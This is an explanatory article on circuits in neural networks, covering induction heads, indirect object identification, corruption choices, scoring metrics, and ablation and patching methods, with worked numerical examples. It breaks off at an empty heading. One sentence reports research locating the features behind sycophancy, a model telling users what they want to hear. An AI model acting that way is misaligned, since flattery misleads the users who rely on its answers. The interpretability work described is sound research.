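# Circuits in neural networks: what they are, how they are found, and how the idea carries over to recurrent reinforcement-learning agents

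## What a circuit is

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers propose as the explanation of one of the network's behaviours, such as a language model finishing a sentence with the right name or an image classifier responding to a dog's head. It consists of the few internal parts that produce the behaviour and the connections between them. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

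The term "circuit" was first used in this sense in 2020, in work on image models. Most research since then has been on language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research. Recurrent networks, which carry values from one time step to the next, need some changes to the method. The definition is hard to understand without a rough picture of how a language model works.

### Inside a transformer

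A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Training sets some of these numbers, the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the others, the activations, from each input. In the simplest kind of network, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

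Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each position in the text. The vector is a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and up to tens of thousands long in a large one. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model has learned for that token. Two kinds of component then add to it in each layer.

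An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including the current one. The larger the dot product of a position's key with the query, the more attention weight that position gets. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the vector at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a wide layer of neurons and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

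The important word in all this is "adds". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream, and they built their whole analysis on the fact that it is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out. After $L$ layers the stream is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

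where $h_0$ is the embedding, $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s MLP block, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of layer $k$'s heads. (Real models also rescale the stream before each component reads it. The formula leaves this out, and most of the rescaling can move into the neighbouring weights.)

Every component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding. So we can split what a component receives into separate contributions from everything before it. Suppose a head in layer 5 reads a single number off the stream. The embedding contributes 0.2 to that number, a head in layer 1 contributes 1.5, and the MLP block in layer 3 contributes −0.3, so the layer-5 head reads 1.4. Without the layer-1 head's contribution, it would read −0.1. The difference, 1.5, is the layer-1 head's direct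 effect. The layer-1 head may also have an indirect effect, because the MLP block in layer 3 reads the stream after the layer-1 head has written to it.

Elhage and colleagues describe the link between two such components as "virtual weights", the product of the matrix with which the earlier component writes and the matrix with which the later one reads. Although this product doesn't exist in the running program, it describes exactly how much of what the earlier component writes reaches the later one directly, however many layers lie between them.

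### A graph with 32,491 edges

This lets researchers draw a transformer as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges carry them between nodes. Each component has an edge to every later component, including those many layers further on. In an ordinary layered network, each layer receives only the output of the layer just before it, so edges that skip layers would make no sense.

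GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, is the model that circuit researchers have studied most. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Its graph has 158 nodes, made up of the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input embedding and the output logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges between these nodes.

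Each head uses its input in three ways, for the query, the key and the value, and each use has its own edges in the count of 32,491. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, layer $\ell$ has $1 + 13\ell$ earlier nodes: the embedding and 13 components from each earlier layer. Each of these nodes sends one edge to each of the 36 inputs of the layer's 12 heads, which gives 31,320 edges over the whole model. The MLP block in each layer receives edges from the same earlier nodes and from the 12 heads in its own layer, which adds 1,014 edges over the whole model. The output node receives edges from all 157 other nodes, so the total is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491.

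If each head has a single input instead, the total for the same model falls to 11,611 edges. The graph therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat this choice as a separate step in circuit research. A graph can stop at heads and MLP blocks or go down to single neurons, and it can have a separate node for each component at each token position. The choice also determines which effects count as direct and which count as passing through other nodes.

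A circuit is a subgraph of whichever graph the researcher has drawn of the network. If the graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, each of which can be included or left out, there are $2^{32{,}491}$ candidate subgraphs, which is far too many to try them all.

### From curve detectors to ablation tests

The original circuits, described in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), were found in the image classifier InceptionV1 and had features as their nodes. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, often a single neuron, that responds to some recognisable property of the image. It defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weights between them, with edges only between features in adjacent layers.

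In a simple example, a neuron that detects curves gets much of its input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from each earlier detector to this neuron form a 5×5 grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When both neurons respond to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires when small, correctly oriented pieces of curve appear at each point along the larger one. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights there, so they inhibit the later neuron. A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. One pathway responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either orientation.

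Olah and colleagues claimed that one can read algorithms directly from such weights. To test this, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. But the method depends on each node already having a clear meaning. The same essay describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 different connections between meanings.

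Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers, starting with toy models that have one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. They still worked mainly from the weights. They also used "circuit" in a second sense that is still used in the literature. A head's "QK circuit" is the matrix that determines which positions attend to which, and its "OV circuit" is the matrix that determines how attending to a token affects the output. These matrices describe a single head and don't by themselves explain a behaviour.

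The present meaning owes more to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tries to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its nodes are attention heads, which may not each have a single meaning, and the paper describes its definition as coarser than the one in *Zoom In*. The paper also added a way to run a circuit by itself, using ablation. Ablating a node means replacing its activation with zero, an average, or the value from another input, in order to remove the information it carries. If every node outside the circuit is ablated, the model's output counts as the circuit's output. Researchers can compare this with the output of the whole model without examining the weights.

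Most later definitions include this test. Hanna and colleagues describe a circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour on a task matches the whole model's. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gives nearly the same definition and adds that such a subgraph often contains less than 5% of a model's edges. Barez and colleagues require only that the parts of a circuit contribute jointly to a behaviour. They also allow nodes to be features as well as components, since some recent work has returned to building circuits from features.

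Other papers define the term more cautiously. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph that "(is alleged to) implement" a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit relative to a stated intervention and measurement method, because the subgraph one finds depends on both. It seems best to treat a circuit as a subgraph that somebody has proposed as an explanation, and to judge separately how good that explanation is.

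### Two heads that complete a pattern

The standard first example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models. Given the text A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C, because C followed B earlier. The same behaviour lets a model complete "Durs" as "Dursley" if the name has already appeared in the text.

A single attention head can't easily do this. At the last B, it can easily attend to the earlier B because the two tokens match. But it has to attend to C, the token after the earlier B, and C alone carries no information about having followed a B. The circuit therefore uses two heads in successive layers.

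The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous position and writes which token is there into the current position's residual stream. After it has run, the stream at position 3 encodes both the current token, C, and the previous token, B.

The head in the second layer is the induction head. It builds its query from the current token, B, and its keys from the records that the previous-token head left. The query for B therefore fits the key at position 3, where C stands. With an invented score of 4 for a match and 0 for anything else, the arithmetic at the last position looks like this:

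| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Score against the query "B" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | C | B | 4 | 0.93 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | B | A | 0 | 0.02 |

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so position 3 gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+4) \approx 0.93$. The induction head then copies the information at position 3, which raises the logit for C.

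Elhage and colleagues checked this account in three ways. First, they measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. In the model they studied, the only substantial link ran from one first-layer head, the previous-token head, into the keys of the induction heads. Second, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though patterns learned from English could not help. Third, they checked the weights for two matrices the account requires, one that matches a token with itself and another that copies a token to itself. On a rough numerical measure of how much a matrix maps things to themselves, the induction heads were at the extreme for both.

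In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in larger models, where weights are much harder to read, so they changed the definition to one based on behavior. They count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. This is a sensible definition for a survey of 34 models, but a head can meet it without anyone having checked how it finds the right position, so the two-step mechanism still has to be shown.

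### Three claims under one word

That shift is one example of a wider ambiguity in claims about circuits. Someone who says they have found a circuit might mean that its parts are causally important for the behaviour, that they are sufficient for it, or that they run a particular algorithm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others.

Importance is the easiest property to show, by ablating the part and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Olsson and colleagues did this for induction heads in small models and found that in-context learning, defined as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start, dropped sharply. For large models they had only correlational evidence. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later ablated a small share of the induction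 heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance.

An important part may not be the only important part, though. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the researchers zeroed the strongest induction head in each of several small open models and compared the damage with that from zeroing 24 randomly chosen heads. The effect was 9.57 standard deviations above the random heads in OPT-125m and also clear in two of the Pythia models, but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head.

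A component's importance also depends on the behaviour being studied. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second set of induction heads that copy whole words and their meanings instead of single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes models that got no credit in training for tokens that an induction head could have predicted. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, yet they still learned to do in-context tasks whose answers don't appear in the input. There is good evidence that induction heads matter for copying, but the evidence now looks weak for Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that they might account for most in-context learning in large models.

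Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by ablating everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is". They run the model on that phrase but give every edge outside the circuit the value it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are" by about the same margin, the circuit is faithful. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likewise treats a subgraph as sufficient if the behaviour survives when all other connections are removed.

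Part of a model can be important without being sufficient, and the reverse is also possible. The induction head is important, but it can't do the job without the previous-token head. To illustrate the reverse, Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Ablating just one wouldn't change the answer, so by the usual test neither is important. Something close to this happened in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the gap between that name's logit and the other name's shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over.

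For this reason, Wang and colleagues ask for completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including backups, and minimal if it contains nothing the task doesn't need. Quantifying these properties takes some work, and the results depend on the ablation method.

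A circuit could do well on all of this without anybody knowing what it computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) separates the "where" of an explanation (the subgraph) from the "what" (the algorithm). It also requires a mapping between them that explains what each activation means in terms of the algorithm's variables. Ablation tests mostly evaluate the "where".

An attention head's role in a circuit can differ from what tests on other inputs suggest. Wang and colleagues found two induction heads in their circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, and both passed the usual tests for an induction head on random tokens. But in that circuit, their output mainly signals the position of the earlier "John" so that later heads can avoid it. The label "copies the next token" alone would therefore misdescribe what they do in this task.

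Even the original two-head account is a simplification. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests it on a small model with a stricter method, which replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the proposed algorithm is right, and then checks whether the behaviour persists. It finds that the induction heads use information from a variety of paths, not just from the previous-token heads and the embeddings.

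A faithful circuit may contain more than one algorithm, and its faithfulness score may not reveal this. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset: adding numbers, and recalling which object is in which box. A standard search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct returned a single circuit with 5% of the model's edges. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means that it matches the whole model. These scores were at least as high as those of circuits found for each task separately.

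## Specifying the behaviour to be explained

Rai and colleagues' search returned one circuit for two unrelated tasks because they had put both tasks in one dataset, and the dataset was all that specified the behaviour to be explained. Before looking inside a model, researchers have to choose a set of prompts, a second set to compare them with, and a numerical measure of the model's performance. These choices affect which components look important, so the same model can yield different circuits for what most people would call the same behaviour.

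### Clean and corrupted pairs

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Much of the computation behind the answer is unrelated to who gets the drink. The model also has to process English grammar and predict that the next word is a name, and ablating the components that do this would also stop the model from answering correctly.

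To set those components aside, researchers pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs only in the detail the behaviour depends on. They run the model on both and move activations between the runs. In activation patching, for example, they run the model on the corrupted prompt but give one component the activation it had on the clean prompt, then measure how far the output moves back towards "Mary". If a component has the same activation in both runs, patching it changes nothing. The explanation therefore tends to leave out whatever the two prompts have in common.

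There are several ways to corrupt the Mary-and-John sentence:

| Corrupted prompt | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | Both names, their order, and the fact that one is repeated | Which name is repeated, so the answer is now "John" |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Alice** gave a drink to | Both names and their order | No name is repeated, so nothing favours "Mary" over "John" |
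| When **Alice** and **Bob** went to the store, **Carol** gave a drink to | The rest of the sentence | The repetition and the names themselves |

Suppose a head only detects that the current name has appeared before. It does the same thing in the clean prompt and the "Mary gave" version, so patching between them won't reveal the head, but patching between the clean prompt and the "Alice gave" version might.

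The choice of which names to change affects which heads activation patching finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the known IOI heads in GPT-2 small. They missed most of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output when they corrupted only the second "John". Almost every version of the technique found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. They recommend trying several corruptions where the task allows it.

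A corruption can also change too much. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a subject-verb agreement dataset that pairs "These students who loved the Borgias" with "This student who loved the Borgias". Both the noun and the word before it change, so a circuit found from this pair might get the number from "These" alone. In a more extreme case, *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses multiple-choice prompts to look for the features in Gemma-2-2B behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The search failed completely when the comparison prompts came from Wikipedia or general web text, because the two sets of prompts differed in format as well as in sycophancy.

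The two prompts usually also need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. This makes pairs awkward to build outside the standard tasks. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this difficulty the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to those tasks. Eleven of the thirteen search methods in their toolkit need pairs. They had to drop 69 of the 334 pairs in a dataset of harmful and harmless requests because the tokens didn't line up.

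### Three ways to score an answer

The usual score for IOI is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". For patching, researchers often rescale it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result in full. Another option is the probability of "Mary". A third is the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution $P$ with the clean one:

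$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

These can disagree completely about which component matters. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of just three tokens, and two heads that we ablate one at a time:

| | Logit "Mary" | Logit "John" | Logit "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
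|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Without head A | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Without head B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Head A raises the logits of both names equally. Removing it sharply lowers the probability of "Mary" but leaves the logit difference at 2. Head B helps to separate the two names. Removing it halves the logit difference but doesn't change the probability of "Mary", because "John" gains exactly the probability that "the" loses. The circuit includes only head B if we measure logit difference, only head A if we measure the probability of "Mary", and both if we measure KL divergence.

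The right answer depends on the behaviour one wants to explain. Head A is essential to producing "Mary" at all but irrelevant to the choice between Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for roughly this reason.

Another problem with probability is that it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has a few heads that lower the score of the right name. When Zhang and Nanda turned the second "John" into "Mary", the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027 for a harmful head. One of the harmful heads scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected it using logit difference. When they replaced all the names, the original answer's probability started at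 0.0005, and they missed both of the harmful heads they were looking for when they used probability.

KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, so it is useful when there isn't an obvious one. But it also counts changes unrelated to the task, and it can fail numerically. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that rounding sometimes gave a token a probability of exactly zero in Pythia-160M, which makes the divergence infinite. Seth and colleagues' toolkit uses logit difference by default in its experiments and offers KL divergence as the alternative, in line with Zhang and Nanda's advice.

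### Noise or another word

That advice also covers how to corrupt a prompt, which researchers did not agree on when Zhang and Nanda wrote. Some replaced a word with a similar one, while others added random noise to its embedding. Meng and colleagues had used noise in 2022 to argue that models recall facts mainly through MLP blocks in their early and middle layers.

Zhang and Nanda repeated that kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The effect of patching the MLP blocks had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak almost disappeared when they used word replacement. The peak with noise was two to five times as high as with word replacement, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, word replacement gave the sharper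 peak.

The behaviour of the IOI heads may explain why the two methods differ. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on it. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", these heads behaved the same way with the names exchanged. Adding noise to that word instead made the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that steer them brought the rescaled logit difference to 1.04 after word replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise.

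Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest that noise puts the model into a state that never occurred in training and disrupts the mechanism under study. They recommend replacing words instead wherever possible. I would add that using noise requires the researcher to choose its strength.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the set of important components changed as the noise grew. They suggest reporting how a circuit varies across a range of corruptions instead of relying on one.

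### The year ending in Greater-Than

Replacing a word doesn't remove the difficulty, as the Greater-Than task shows. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any ending from 33 to 99 is a sensible continuation. With so many right answers, they scored the model by adding up probabilities:

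$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

where $YY$ is the ending of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$. GPT-2 small scores 0.817 out of a possible 1. But a model that ignored the start year and always answered "99" would score a perfect 1, so they added a second measure, $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$, which checks for a sharp cutoff at the start year. The circuit they found does worse than the whole model on the first measure (0.727) and slightly better on the second (0.08 against 0.06).

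In the corrupted prompt, the start year is changed to end in 01, so almost any ending for the end year is acceptable. This removes the lower limit but keeps the sentence and the century the same. It is still the convention, and *Beyond Patching* used it in November 2026.

But how much the change removes depends on the clean prompt. If the war began in 1705, only the endings 02 to 05 are wrong in the clean prompt and right in the corrupted one. If it began in 1785, there are 84 such endings. A component that helps rule out 1760 could show up in the second comparison but not in the first.

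Wu and colleagues grouped Greater-Than prompts by the tens digit of the start year and searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, always using 1301 as the corrupted year. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, prompts from different groups gave different circuits. They take this as evidence that the model handles the groups differently. That may be so, but the comparison between the original and corrupted prompts also changes from group to group, and it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from each.

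Wu and colleagues' results for subject-verb agreement are harder to dismiss, because the sentence structure varies in that task. The circuits for GPT-2 small fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. In one test, they applied the circuit found for one sentence to another with a different structure. The whole model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, but the circuit gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher than the right one. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every way of phrasing it.

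Méloux and colleagues give some reason for caution about that conclusion. When they paraphrased prompts and repeated the search, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.80, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. The two results may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset before choosing edges, and an average can stay steady even if individual prompts differ a lot.

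### Splitting a dataset by mechanism

This averaging is the step that Rai and colleagues question. Most search methods score every edge on every example, average the scores and keep the highest. If some examples use one mechanism and others use another, the average combines them. In the mixture of addition and box questions, 28% of the circuit's edges also appeared in both of the circuits found for the separate tasks. Another 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's tasks, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. (A score of 0 is what the model gets with everything corrupted, so a circuit can score below it.)

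Rai and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names involved, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. For 136 pairs of variants, they checked whether each circuit still worked on the other variant:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
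| Only one transfers | 86 |
| Neither transfers | 7 |

In one case, the model Qwen2.5-7B had to recall an object from a list of eight. The circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The 7 pairs in the last row are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one circuit might contain most of the other. The box task also supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Still, fewer than a third of the pairs gave the result expected if each task had a single mechanism that the search reliably finds.

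Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar view of IOI with a method that traces a circuit for each prompt without using a corrupted prompt. The circuits still formed distinct clusters, and the choice of corruption can't be responsible for the differences between them. In GPT-2, the clusters depended mostly on whether Mary or John came first, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes of wording.

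Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, is to split the dataset before searching. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately for each example.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per example, and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm.
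4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Clustering worked well on mixtures of different tasks. It split a GPT-2 dataset that combined IOI with the completion of repeated sequences into seven groups, each containing examples of only one task. Results within tasks were more mixed. For the 7 pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred to the other variant, clustering put all of the IOI examples and 87–99% of the box examples into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% expected from random grouping. The circuits from these groups divided the examples clearly in four of the seven cases and weakly in a fifth, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

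Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right. The method relies on accurate edge scores for single examples, where the scores are noisiest. In the within-task tests, it also relied on knowing the number of variants, because the automatic rule for choosing the number of groups split these smaller datasets too finely. Someone starting with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know that number.

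## Locating a circuit by ablation and patching

Once researchers have chosen the prompts and the score, they replace one activation inside the model, run the rest of the computation, and measure how the score changes. The result depends heavily on the replacement value.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

There are three common replacements. For a component $f$ and an input $x$, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write them as

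$$f(x) \leftarrow 0, \qquad f(x) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x)], \qquad f(x) \leftarrow f(\tilde{x})$$

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Resampling ablation, or interchange ablation, replaces it with the component's activation on a different input $\tilde{x}$, usually the corrupted counterpart of the clean prompt.

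Suppose a head outputs 12 when the answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. The output then has a constant part, 10, and an informative part, which is +2 or −2. A later neuron reads the output $x$ and computes $\max(0, x - 7)$. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", the three ablations do this:

| Replacement | Head's output | Neuron's output | What the ablation removes |
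|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | Nothing |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | The information and the constant part |
| Mean | 10 | 3 | The information |
| Resampling from a "John" prompt | 8 | 1 | The information, with the opposite information put in its place |

Zero ablation can make a component look important even when it carries no information. Suppose a head outputs 10 on every input, which keeps a later neuron's activation at 3. Zeroing the head would switch the neuron off, even though the head's output never varies. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation in their IOI study and suspected that later parts of the model relied on the average output of earlier ones.

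Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, so they had to choose which sentences to average over. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, so that the average for a verb's position came only from verbs.

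The mean may be a value that the component never outputs, like 10 for the head in the example. Chan and colleagues argued that zeros and means both push the model too far from states it can really be in. Conmy and colleagues cite this argument, but say they prefer resampling because more interpretability projects had used it. However, resampling adds wrong information as well as removing the right information, and it can't reveal a component that does the same thing on the original and corrupted inputs. Conmy and colleagues found this in some tiny transformers that used the positions of tokens as well as their identities. The search missed every component that depended on position alone until they scrambled the positions in the corrupted inputs.

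### Patching in two directions

Resampling ablation is one of the two directions of activation patching. It starts from a clean run and corrupts one part of it, which researchers often call noising:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but give one component its stored corrupted activation. Everything after that component computes as usual.
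3. Record how far the score falls below its clean value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each component.

The other direction, denoising, starts from a corrupted run and restores one part of it:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but give one component its stored clean activation.
3. Record how far the score rises towards its clean value.
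4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each component.

Either way, testing each component takes one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), in addition to the run that stores the activations. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so testing them all takes 156 of these passes for each batch of prompts.

Cirillo and colleagues trained an image transformer to classify spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced one MLP block's activation with the same block's activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching the block in the first layer raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change the model's answer, and patching the block in either of the next two layers also changed it. They conclude that these early blocks are causally responsible for the prediction. That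 is true in a weak sense, but an early block passes information about the whole sound to everything after it, so swapping its activation is close to swapping the input. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model distinguishes a vacuum cleaner from rain.

It would be natural to expect the two directions to agree, with the components that do most damage when corrupted also doing most good when restored. They often don't. Take two components, $a$ and $b$, that both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and an output that combines them in one of three ways:

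| Output | Clean run | Clean run with $a$ corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with $a$ restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a + b$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the output is $\max(a, b)$, corrupting either component alone does nothing, because the other still holds the output at 1. A researcher who only corrupts clean runs will therefore conclude that neither component matters, even though restoring either one to a corrupted run fully restores the output. If the output is $\min(a, b)$, corrupting either component destroys the output, but restoring just one has no effect. Of the three functions, only the sum allows a researcher to detect both components either by corrupting them one at a time or by restoring them one at a time.

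Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. They built each gate in a one-layer transformer with two heads. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ means $\max(0, z)$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is an AND gate and $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is an OR gate. When both heads output 1, each gate outputs 1. When one head outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, the AND gate outputs 0 and the OR gate still outputs 1. One ordinary nonlinear neuron with the right constants is therefore enough to build either gate. Most search methods corrupt clean runs, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is why the circuits these methods return tend to leave out redundant parts.

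### Testing one route at a time

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so the result mixes the component's direct effect with its indirect ones. Suppose a head outputs 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A second head copies the first head's output, and a third adds the two outputs, giving 4 on the clean prompt. Patching in the first head's corrupted output lowers the third head's total to 0. Half of that drop comes through the second head, but ordinary patching can't separate it from the first head's direct effect.

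Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. The researcher picks a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which might be another head's query or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender fixed at its corrupted activation and every other head fixed at its clean one. Record what the receiver would now compute.
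4. Run it on the clean prompt one last time, changing only the receiver to the value recorded in step 3. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the score.

In the example, step 3 holds the second head at 2 while the first goes to 0, so the third head's total is 2. The direct route therefore accounts for 2 of the 4.

Wang and colleagues fixed the other heads but let the MLP blocks recompute, so a "direct" route in their results may run through one or more MLP blocks. Fixing the MLP blocks too would measure a narrower effect and could give a different list of important heads.

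### How GPT-2 small finds "Mary"

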